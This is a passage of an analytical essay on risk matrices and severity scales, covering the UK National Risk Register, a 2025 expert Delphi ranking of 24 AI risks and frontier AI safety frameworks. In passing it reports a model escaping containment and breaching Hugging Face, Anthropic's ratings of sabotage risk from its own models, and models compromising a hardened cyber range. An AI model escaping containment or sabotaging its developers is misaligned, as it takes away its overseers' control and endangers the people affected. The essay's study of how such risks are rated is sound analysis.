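Participants also had to choose whether to lower a risk's likelihood or its impact by one level, at the same cost. They slightly preferred lowering impact (an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1 in the first experiment), and changing the format did not affect this preference.

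According to the leaflet, people favoured measures that moved a risk from one colour to another, and highly numerate people showed this bias most. The bias could cost the invented company money. Cutting the chance of a deleted database from 30% to 19% saves $220,000 a year and moves the hazard from high to medium. Cutting the chance of a bulk release of records from 0.5% to 0.1% saves $1.6 million a year, but the rating stays at medium. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when a matrix is meant to inform people rather than persuade them.

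### The UK National Risk Register

The British government used the growing cells before the full study appeared. HM Government's *National Risk Register 2020 edition* (2020) plots 38 groups of risks on a grid whose cells get larger towards the top right, and lists the Winton Centre among its contributors. It labels the impact levels A to E instead of 1 to 625. The experiments had found a large effect from the numerical labels but little from the growing cells.

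However, labels of 1 to 625 would have been hard to justify on the impact axis, because no single multiplier describes its steps. The register's bands for deaths rise about fivefold, from 9–40 to 41–200 to 201–1,000, but its bands for economic damage rise tenfold. Assessors scored each risk from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact, including public outrage and damage to international relations, and combined the scores. Each group's position is also an average of the risks within it, which can hide a severe risk grouped with milder ones.

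The latest edition of the UK Government's register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published in July for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. It covers 95 risks, eight of them linked scenarios. The accompanying guide numbers both axes from 1 to 5. It gives a percentage range beside each likelihood level, but only a number and a word for each impact level. Readers therefore get the kind of likelihood figures that helped the Illinois volunteers, but also the plain numbering that did worse in the Cambridge experiment.

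Neither grid has a separate entry for AI. None of the 38 entries in 2020 was about AI. In 2023 the government removed long-term "chronic" risks from the register, and Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, lists AI among them. The Cabinet Office said it left them out to make the register as usable as possible for people who prepare for emergencies. It moved them to a separate assessment, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks.

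In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 2026 edition keeps that classification. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, and describes AI as speeding up cyber attacks. Officials responsible for each sudden, or "acute", risk must also show how AI and other chronic risks could worsen it.

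This arrangement suits gradual changes such as cheaper hacking, which makes attacks already on the matrix more likely. It is less suited to accidents caused by AI systems. The UK government defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response. A sudden loss of control of an AI system would fit the definition of an acute risk. When AI does raise the rating of a cyber attack, readers can't tell from the matrix how much of the rating is due to AI.

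### The case for a grid in the meeting room

RUSI (2021), a British defence think tank, criticised the register during the coronavirus pandemic, arguing that ranking threats by likelihood is not the same as managing them. Defenders of the risk matrix mostly agree. Talbot says that choosing measures is the risk manager's job, and that the matrix is meant to keep a workshop on track, get people to discuss the risks and identify those that need attention first. He says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating.

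Talbot illustrates this with an invented case. A team rates the risk that an employee slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe and suffers a minor injury. It first rates the likelihood as "unlikely" and the consequence as "insignificant". Then it checks the incident reports, finds more than seven such accidents in ten years and realises that an internal committee might investigate. The risk rating rises from very low to low. He adds that calling a plumber would be cheap, so the company should not decide by the rating alone.

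Talbot also argues that exact order seldom matters, because a risk in the top ten needs attention whether it is third or fourth. This is reasonable for screening when hazards are spread widely over the grid, since ranking errors then mostly involve risks of similar size. The argument is weaker when the top severity level has no upper limit, because the third and fourth risks may then differ a thousandfold.

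Two of Talbot's other claims are too strong. He writes that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards, but a list of well-measured accident rates can reliably compare most pairs. He also says that adding the two level numbers gives the same priorities in practice as multiplying them, but the two methods can order hazards differently, as they do with the ISO 26262 ranks for road vehicles. He has helped build risk assessment software that includes matrices, so he has a stake in the debate, as Krisper did on the other side.

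Given their evidence of bias, Siefert and Smith defend the matrix more modestly, as a subjective but useful way to verify that someone has paid attention to each risk. A register could serve that purpose even if all its ratings were wrong.

### Against a list or an estimate

There is little evidence that people decide better with a matrix than with something simpler. As of 2014, Thomas and colleagues had found no published study showing an improvement, and in 2021 Sutherland and colleagues still described little empirical work on whether matrices support understanding and decisions. Sutherland and colleagues' own experiments come closest to testing this directly. In the second experiment, people who read the standard and logarithmic grids correctly answered 1.1 and 1.4 more of the 24 basic and comparison questions, respectively, than people who read text. This is a small advantage in understanding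 risks that someone else had already rated, and the experiment compared the grids with a paragraph rather than a ranked list.

Other research compares one kind of matrix with another. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios on an ordinary matrix and on one that let them mark a range on each axis to show their uncertainty. Such a study can help people design better matrices, but it can't show whether the professionals needed a matrix at all.

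The benefit to discussion is plausible, and someone could test it by giving some teams a grid and others a plain list of the same hazards. In Talbot's example, the incident reports corrected the rating, and a team given a list and asked "how often has this happened?" would have found the same accidents.

Numerical estimates don't correct bad judgement either, since a person who overestimates small probabilities will do so in percentages as well as in words. But they do show how much people disagree. Suppose three of the company's engineers put the yearly chance of a bulk release of records at 0.1%, 0.9% and 1.1%. On the grid, the first two rate it "unlikely" and the third rates it "possible". Yet the first two estimates differ by $3.2 million a year in expected loss, and the second and third by only $800,000.

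## An expert ranking of 24 AI risks on a five-level scale

Risk assessors can state probabilities directly instead of using a grid, as 272 experts did for AI risks in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimates of the chance that each of 24 risks would cause each of five levels of harm. The experts answered in percentages, but the study's main ranking averages the numbers of the levels, so it can place a small harm above an enormous one.

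### Three rounds of estimates

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. They came from 37 countries. Almost half worked at universities, and 4% at leading AI companies.

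The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into categories such as discrimination, fraud, weapons and loss of privacy. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew. Panels ranged from 34 members for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that people can't interpret.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the levels "negligible", "minor", "substantial", "severe" and "catastrophic", according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

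Experts who divide points among severity levels don't have to choose a single outcome to plot. An expert who expects a risk to cause no harm, but fears it might kill millions, can put 80 points on "negligible" and 20 on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues chose this method because a single rating would have hidden that uncertainty.

### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale from two sources. One is the AI Harm Framework that Hoffmann and Frase published in 2023 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The other is a set of severity scales from 2024 by Simon Mylius, who also contributed to the study. The finished scale covers ten kinds of harm, four of which appear here:

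| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, at most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | None, but worse injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
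| 4 Severe | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The invented company's refunds would be minor on this scale, its deleted database substantial and its release of patients' records severe.

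No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as BP's $50 billion loss from Macondo. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey found this too low, and some risks, such as cybercrime, already do more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion and left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. They decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey more demanding.

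The gap could matter a great deal for financial harms. If losses have a tail like that of cyber incidents, with a Pareto exponent of about 1.15, then 93% of losses above $10 billion are below $100 billion. An expert who counts losses between $10 billion and $100 billion as catastrophic would estimate a chance of catastrophe 14 times as high as an equally well-informed expert who counts them as severe.

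MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, told experts to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible. As in NVIDIA's preliminary assessment, this works only if each level is about equally serious for every kind of harm. But the ratio between the money and death thresholds changes across levels. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so the ratio at both is $1 million per death. At level 5, the thresholds are a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death.

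The severity of other kinds of harm is even harder to compare. A data breach affecting two million people and an authoritarian takeover are both "severe". If the new regime also put everyone under total surveillance, the takeover would count as "catastrophic" under the privacy column. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say a better scale would need its own Delphi study.

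Until there is agreement on such a scale, experts could rate each kind of harm separately, as British officials do before combining the scores in the National Risk Register. In this survey, that would have required ten distributions for every risk and scenario. It was reasonable for Saeri and colleagues to use one scale, because the survey already asked about 24 risks, seven groups of people and organisations, and 14 industries. But readers can't tell from a rating of "catastrophic" whether an expert was thinking of deaths, financial losses or the end of democracy.

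Experts also rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm suited this category because they all concern people, property or the environment. Saeri and colleagues left the category out of the main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

### Averaging the levels

To summarise each distribution, the researchers multiplied each level's number by its probability and added the results:

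expected severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which levels 1 to 5 have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which gives an average level of 2.55. The formula has the same form as expected loss but uses level numbers in place of losses, so the result depends on how the levels are numbered.

In one hypothetical case, a faulty AI system for sorting emergency patients is certain to kill between 1 and 99 people by 2030. In another, a pathogen designed with AI has a 60% chance of harming nobody and a 40% chance of killing more than a million people.

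| | Average level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty system | 1 × 3 = 3.0 | At most 99 |
| Pathogen | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 | At least 400,000 |

The faulty system ranks higher, although the pathogen has at least 4,000 times as many expected deaths. If "catastrophic" counted as 7 instead of 5, the pathogen would average 3.4 and rank first.

Each step up the scale adds one point, regardless of how much harm it adds. Moving ten percentage points from "negligible" to "minor" raises the average by 0.1, as does moving the same amount from "severe" to "catastrophic". On the scale for deaths, the first change adds some injuries, while the second can add hundreds of thousands of expected deaths.

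Saeri and colleagues say that ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact. Ranking them by average level would follow this advice only if each step on the scale represented the same amount of harm.

### How false information reached the top five

These are the five risks with the highest averages under business as usual, with the number of experts who claimed knowledge of each:

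| Risk | Experts | Average level | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or the AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other. "False information" covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

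The averages differ by only 0.05, but the highest chance of catastrophe is 1.7 times the lowest. False information makes up for its lower chance of catastrophe at the lower levels of harm. Without the catastrophic points, its average is 3.21, the highest of the five, while the average for dangerous capabilities is 3.08, the lowest. So the experts expected false information to do more harm than dangerous capabilities in cases short of catastrophe, and those cases have a good deal of weight in the average.

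Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, ranked outside the top five. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations would lower its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a chance of about 17% under business as usual. That business-as-usual figure is higher than those for false information and competitive dynamics, although both rank above misalignment by average rating.

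The experts' comments help explain this. According to a summary that the researchers showed to the panel, some experts thought misalignment was implausible with current AI systems, while others thought it was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic". A panel divided like this produces a distribution somewhat like the pathogen's, with more weight at both ends, so the average can be low even when the chance of catastrophe is substantial.

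Environmental harm also missed the top five, with a 17% chance of catastrophe according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Governance failure has a 14% chance, so at least seven of the 24 risks are more likely to be catastrophic than false information.

### Changing the value of a catastrophe

The published figures are enough to test how far the ranking depends on the numbering. If "catastrophic" counts as v instead of 5 and the other levels keep their numbers, then

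new average = old average + (v − 5) × chance of catastrophe

| Risk | v = 5 | v = 10 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 4.57 | 23.9 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 4.54 | 23.4 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 4.37 | 20.6 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 4.32 | 19.3 |
| False information | 3.44 | 4.08 | 15.6 |
| Misalignment | At most 3.44 | At most 4.3 | About 17 to 21 |

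Power centralization overtakes competitive dynamics once v exceeds about 6.4. Misalignment was not in the top five, so its old average was at most 3.44. If that average was 3.0, misalignment overtakes false information when v reaches about 15. At v = 100, misalignment is ahead regardless of how its other points were distributed.

A value of 100 is modest for this scale. It makes a catastrophe 25 times as bad as a severe outcome, but in deaths even the smallest catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the middle of the "severe" level, which is 10,000 deaths on a logarithmic scale. With these death tolls, catastrophes would account for at least 95% of the expected harm from false information, and even more of the harm from the other four risks in the top five. The ranking would then depend mostly on each risk's chance of catastrophe.

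The order of the levels alone is not enough to rank dangerous capabilities against false information, because each is more likely than the other to reach some level. A risk's average level equals 1 plus the sum of its probabilities of reaching level 2 or higher, level 3 or higher, level 4 or higher, and level 5. Dangerous capabilities is 8.7 percentage points more likely than false information to reach level 5, which alone would make its average 0.087 higher. Its average is only 0.05 higher, so false information must be more likely to reach at least one of the lower levels.

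Ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe is also flawed, because the open-ended top level covers everything from a million deaths to human extinction. If a misalignment catastrophe would typically kill 100 million people and a weapons catastrophe two million, misalignment would be by far the larger risk despite its lower probability of catastrophe. One participant, writing about the loss of a shared sense of reality, suggested that the scale might need a level above "catastrophic".

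### What a 21.5% chance of catastrophe means

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the experts' estimate of the chance of reaching the top level in at least one of the ten columns. A financial loss of $100 billion would also count, so the figure is not the chance that AI kills a million people. But Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions".

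The $100 billion need not come from a single event either. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was to "occur" over five years. One participant, commenting on false information, put scam losses in Australia at around $10 billion a year and global losses "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The $20 billion figure makes sense if the participant divided the $100 billion threshold by five years. On this reading, many ordinary scams could add up to a catastrophe. The example also fits better under fraud, which is a separate category in the study.

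Lower levels are even easier to reach by adding up small harms. PPC Land quotes a participant who called the question "severely flawed" because the damage would already exceed $1 million if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work to AI. The total would be $10 million, well inside the "substantial" level, and 20 designers would be enough to reach that level.

Participants were also unsure what to compare the harm with. One asked whether to estimate all the harm from unequal performance of AI systems or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a formula for kidney function that performs worse for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that the same patients can't get, it is unclear how many of their deaths should be attributed to the formula. After Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, announced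 the study on an online forum in Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a similar point, asking how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, since AI might just be becoming part of activities that were already dangerous.

For cybercrime, an expert's rating could depend heavily on whether they count all damage from AI-assisted attacks or only the additional damage from AI. If damage already exceeds $10 billion a year and AI becomes part of most attacks, a total of $100 billion over five years may seem quite likely on the first count but may not on the second.

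These ambiguities weaken the comparison with other dangerous industries. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and 18 of the 24 risks reach that figure. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who led the research group, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is fair for a 10% chance of a million deaths, but less so for a 10% chance of $20 billion a year in losses spread across the world economy, and the survey does not separate the two. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it.

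### Panels, intervals and forecasters

The 95% intervals in the table show how much the results might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not whether the experts are right. If the panels are treated as independent, the gap of 8.7 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even though the intervals overlap slightly. The gap of about 4 points between misalignment and false information could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for ranking misalignment higher is only suggestive. The averaging is flawed whatever the true percentages are.

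The averages give even less reason to rank the top five. The gap of 0.05 of a level between first and fifth place would be statistically significant only if the individual experts' averages had a standard deviation below about 0.17 of a level. That would be remarkable agreement, and Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe.

Different people also rated different risks. If weapons specialists are generally more alarmed than misinformation specialists, the ranking partly reflects who joined which panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for surveys like this may be more worried than their peers.

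A separate question avoided this problem by asking all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%). Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6%. False information and competitive dynamics dropped out of the top five. People's overreliance on AI ranked eighth here but twentieth by average severity. This question needs no severity scale, but experts may have chosen risks that were in the news or in fields they knew little about.

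Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments in which estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But at least one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the gap between the tournament estimates and the specialists' does not show how much the specialists exaggerated, if they did. On forecasting platforms, estimates for more comparable questions were within a factor of ten of the experts'. This gives some support to the general size of the experts' estimates, but a factor of ten is far larger than any difference among the top five risks.

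The estimates are also a year old in a fast-moving field. Axios links the study to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, eight months after the experts gave their last answers.

### From averages to headlines

The study reports the chance of catastrophe separately from the average, so readers can see where the two differ. By default, the chart in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* sorts risks by the catastrophic share, though readers can switch to the average. The catastrophic share is the better default because readers can understand it without accepting any numbering of the levels.

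But the summaries lead with the five risks that have the highest averages. The study's abstract says that "the five most severe harms" were likely to come from those risks, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls them the risks with "the most severe expected harms". Readers can easily mistake the list for the most likely catastrophes. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, an article for MIT's business school, describes the five as "the most likely to produce the most severe harms". Axios says that they stood out with higher probabilities and prints the chance of catastrophe for each. Its list includes false information, at 12.8%, but leaves out misalignment and environmental harm, both at about 17%.

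MIT Sloan warns against combining the percentages, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics overlaps with almost every other category, since a race does its damage by making accidents and misuse more likely. Slattery tells Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The ranking therefore lists a cause alongside its effects, and a government that slowed the race might reduce several other risks at once.

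### What mitigation would change

Experts thought that pragmatic mitigations would lower the average level for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53. The similar reductions hide large differences in the chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
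| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

Competitive dynamics ties for the highest average under business as usual, but its chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, the same as for false information. Environmental harm ties for the highest remaining chance of catastrophe despite ranking outside the top five, though only 34 experts said they knew the subject.

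Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations behind these estimates only briefly, to avoid steering the answers, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask what any measure would cost or which measures would work. A regulator can learn from the survey that experts expect sensible policy to work well against a race between developers, but not whether those experts had in mind a treaty, a licensing law or a voluntary promise.

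## Ratings and tiers in AI safety frameworks and official rules

AI companies and the officials who oversee them mostly don't use percentages, unlike the experts in the Delphi study, who gave one for every level of harm. Official guidance generally lets an organisation choose how to rate its risks, and a European code lists the risk matrix among the acceptable choices. The largest developers sort their models into tiers by ability and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain tier. This system doesn't involve multiplying ranks, so it avoids the problem with NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64. But models that differ greatly in ability can share a tier, and a model's tier does not show how likely harm is.

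### NIST and ISO/IEC 23894

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, for any organisation that develops or uses AI. NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It advises organisations to record both and use them to set priorities, but prescribes no grid, scale or formula. It also wants organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that NIST gives organisations little help defining or using that limit.

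ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard also from 2023, adds advice on AI to the risk management process of ISO 31000. Assessors may express likelihood in words or numbers, and they should distinguish the consequences for individuals and society from those for the organisation. Making that distinction would stop the invented company from capping the loss from a release of patients' records at its own value.

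A team could follow either document using the nine-cell grid that ranked the records below the database, or using a full set of probabilities and losses. The documents don't cause the faults of risk matrices, but they don't prevent them either.

### What the EU code accepts

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. One chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.

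Under Measure 3.4, providers must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. They may give the result in words, in numbers or in something between the two. The measure includes three examples of an acceptable estimate:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a risk matrix in words, such as an "unlikely" probability and a "high" impact
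- a risk matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

The first example fits poorly with the duty to estimate both probability and severity, because "moderate" could describe a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. The second gives probability and severity separately, but readers still need to know what the provider means by "unlikely". The third retains much more information. A 1–2% chance of €1–2 billion in damage implies an expected loss between €10 million and €40 million, which readers can compare with other risks.

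The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). The code still appears to be in use in its original form. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets the rules on who at a provider must own and check each risk, and treats the code's measures as current.

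Martino Lena objects that the Commission's AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that providers partly write themselves and that are hard to compare. Measure 3.4 adds to this difficulty, because if two providers both report a "moderate" risk of cyberattacks, officials cannot tell which risk is larger unless both also say what the word means in figures. The requirement for state-of-the-art methods could eventually help, since a provider would find it harder to defend a rating of "moderate" with no figure once its competitors were publishing numbers.

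### Tiers decide what happens next

Whether a provider may release a model depends on more than the risk estimate under Measure 3.4. Measure 4.1 also requires providers to define tiers for each systemic risk and explain how they use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities, and they may also include risk estimates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, followed the same approach in a sample framework based on an earlier draft of the code. Its "unacceptable" tier for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do.

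Providers must also leave a safety margin for errors, including tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any so far. The code suggests giving this estimate as a time range or probability distribution. A provider could therefore publish a probability distribution for when a dangerous ability will arrive, but rate the harm that might follow only as "moderate".

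The code also requires providers to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable. Verbal ratings such as "moderate" make this particularly hard because they can't be combined mathematically, as probabilities can. For example, four independent risks with a 1% chance each give a 3.9% chance that at least one will happen.

The AI Act also has a cruder tier. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic) is presumed to pose systemic risk, and a model trained with a thousand times that many falls in the same class. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk but a useful first filter, because developers can measure and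 forecast it early.

### How three developers set their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. To set one, the developer works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and which abilities that would require. It then tests each new model for those abilities. If the model has them, the developer must put the safeguards in place before going ahead.

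OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each danger it tracks. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its February 2025 framework defines them as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes (quoted in Collman, Rogero and Brewer, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*).

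Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time, and level 3 covered models with certain dangerous abilities. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic later redefined the levels as sets of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds determining when each set applied.

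All three companies therefore use ordinal scales and rely only on the order of the levels, though some scales have just two levels, below the threshold and at or above it.

The companies do not attach a probability of harm to their levels. Collman and colleagues read five frameworks, from these three companies, Meta and xAI. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying safeguards, or described a process for estimating probabilities. The frameworks dated from March 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's was from 2023. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap across twelve companies. It scored each framework on 65 criteria from established risk management, and every company got less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without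 a measurable condition.

The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They are weighted averages of judgements about documents, so they share some of the weaknesses of other scores and provide little evidence of how well a company behaves. The vague wording still matters because California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. An official would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise that depended on the meaning of "severe".

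### Two models rated "Critical"

Critical is OpenAI's top cybersecurity level. By August 2026, OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The threshold thus affected a commercial decision before anyone was sure the model had reached it, and without an estimate of how much damage attackers would do.

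OpenAI later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried both on its hardest simulated company network and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without help in every run they completed, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The institute says this supports the Critical rating.

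Some conditions also made the test easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions matter more for predicting the models' effect on real companies than for judging what the models can do. That effect depends on who can use the models, how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders react, and the "Critical" rating does not cover these factors.

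The rating also doesn't distinguish between Critical models. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168, so $100,000 would pay for about 600 attempts. If a later model did the same for $1.68, that money would pay for about 60,000 attempts and many more criminals could afford to try, but the model would still be rated Critical. The success rate in the institute's test wouldn't necessarily show the difference either, because it can't rise above 100%.

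This is range compression with an open top level, as in the oil-industry grid that put Macondo in the same column as a $21 million loss. It does less harm here because the level is a trigger, so an assessment only has to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Compression becomes a problem when the right safeguards depend on how far past the threshold a model is, since safeguards that suffice for a model just inside the Critical level may fail for a far more capable one.

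The EU code partly addresses the problem of open-ended top tiers by requiring a provider's tiers to include at least one that its model has not reached. A provider whose model is in its highest cybersecurity tier therefore has to define a higher one. The new top tier will also be open-ended, but the provider has to say in advance what would count as worse than the tier below.

### What "low" means in Anthropic's risk reports

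Besides setting thresholds, Anthropic publishes reports that rate the risk from its models in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rates the risk that the company's models would act on their own in harmful ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April, it called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios.

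The April rating is an example of range compression. Anthropic believed that the risk had gone up, but the main label stayed the same, and the change appeared only in the words after the comma. Readers can see from the August rating that the risk has risen again, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Anthropic explains one vague risk term with two others. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models pose no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic describes severity in similar language, saying that the worst versions of the threat could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of major harms by future, more powerful AI systems.

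The harm being rated is therefore a rise in the probability of another harm, so a reader has to fill in three quantities. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1% chance that a model does something that raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and assume the catastrophe would kill a million people, which gives 100 expected deaths. Another might assume a 5% chance, a rise of five points and a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, which gives 250,000 expected deaths. Both could call the risk "low" even though their estimates differ by a factor of 2,500.

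The August report also combines verbal ratings. Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of three factors: the chance that the misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. It rates most of these factors in words, from "very low" to "high". Some of this reasoning is sound without numbers. A product of probabilities cannot be larger than its smallest factor, so one "very low" probability keeps the combined probability very low. But the harm factor has no fixed upper limit, so a very small chance of an enormous harm can still be a large risk.

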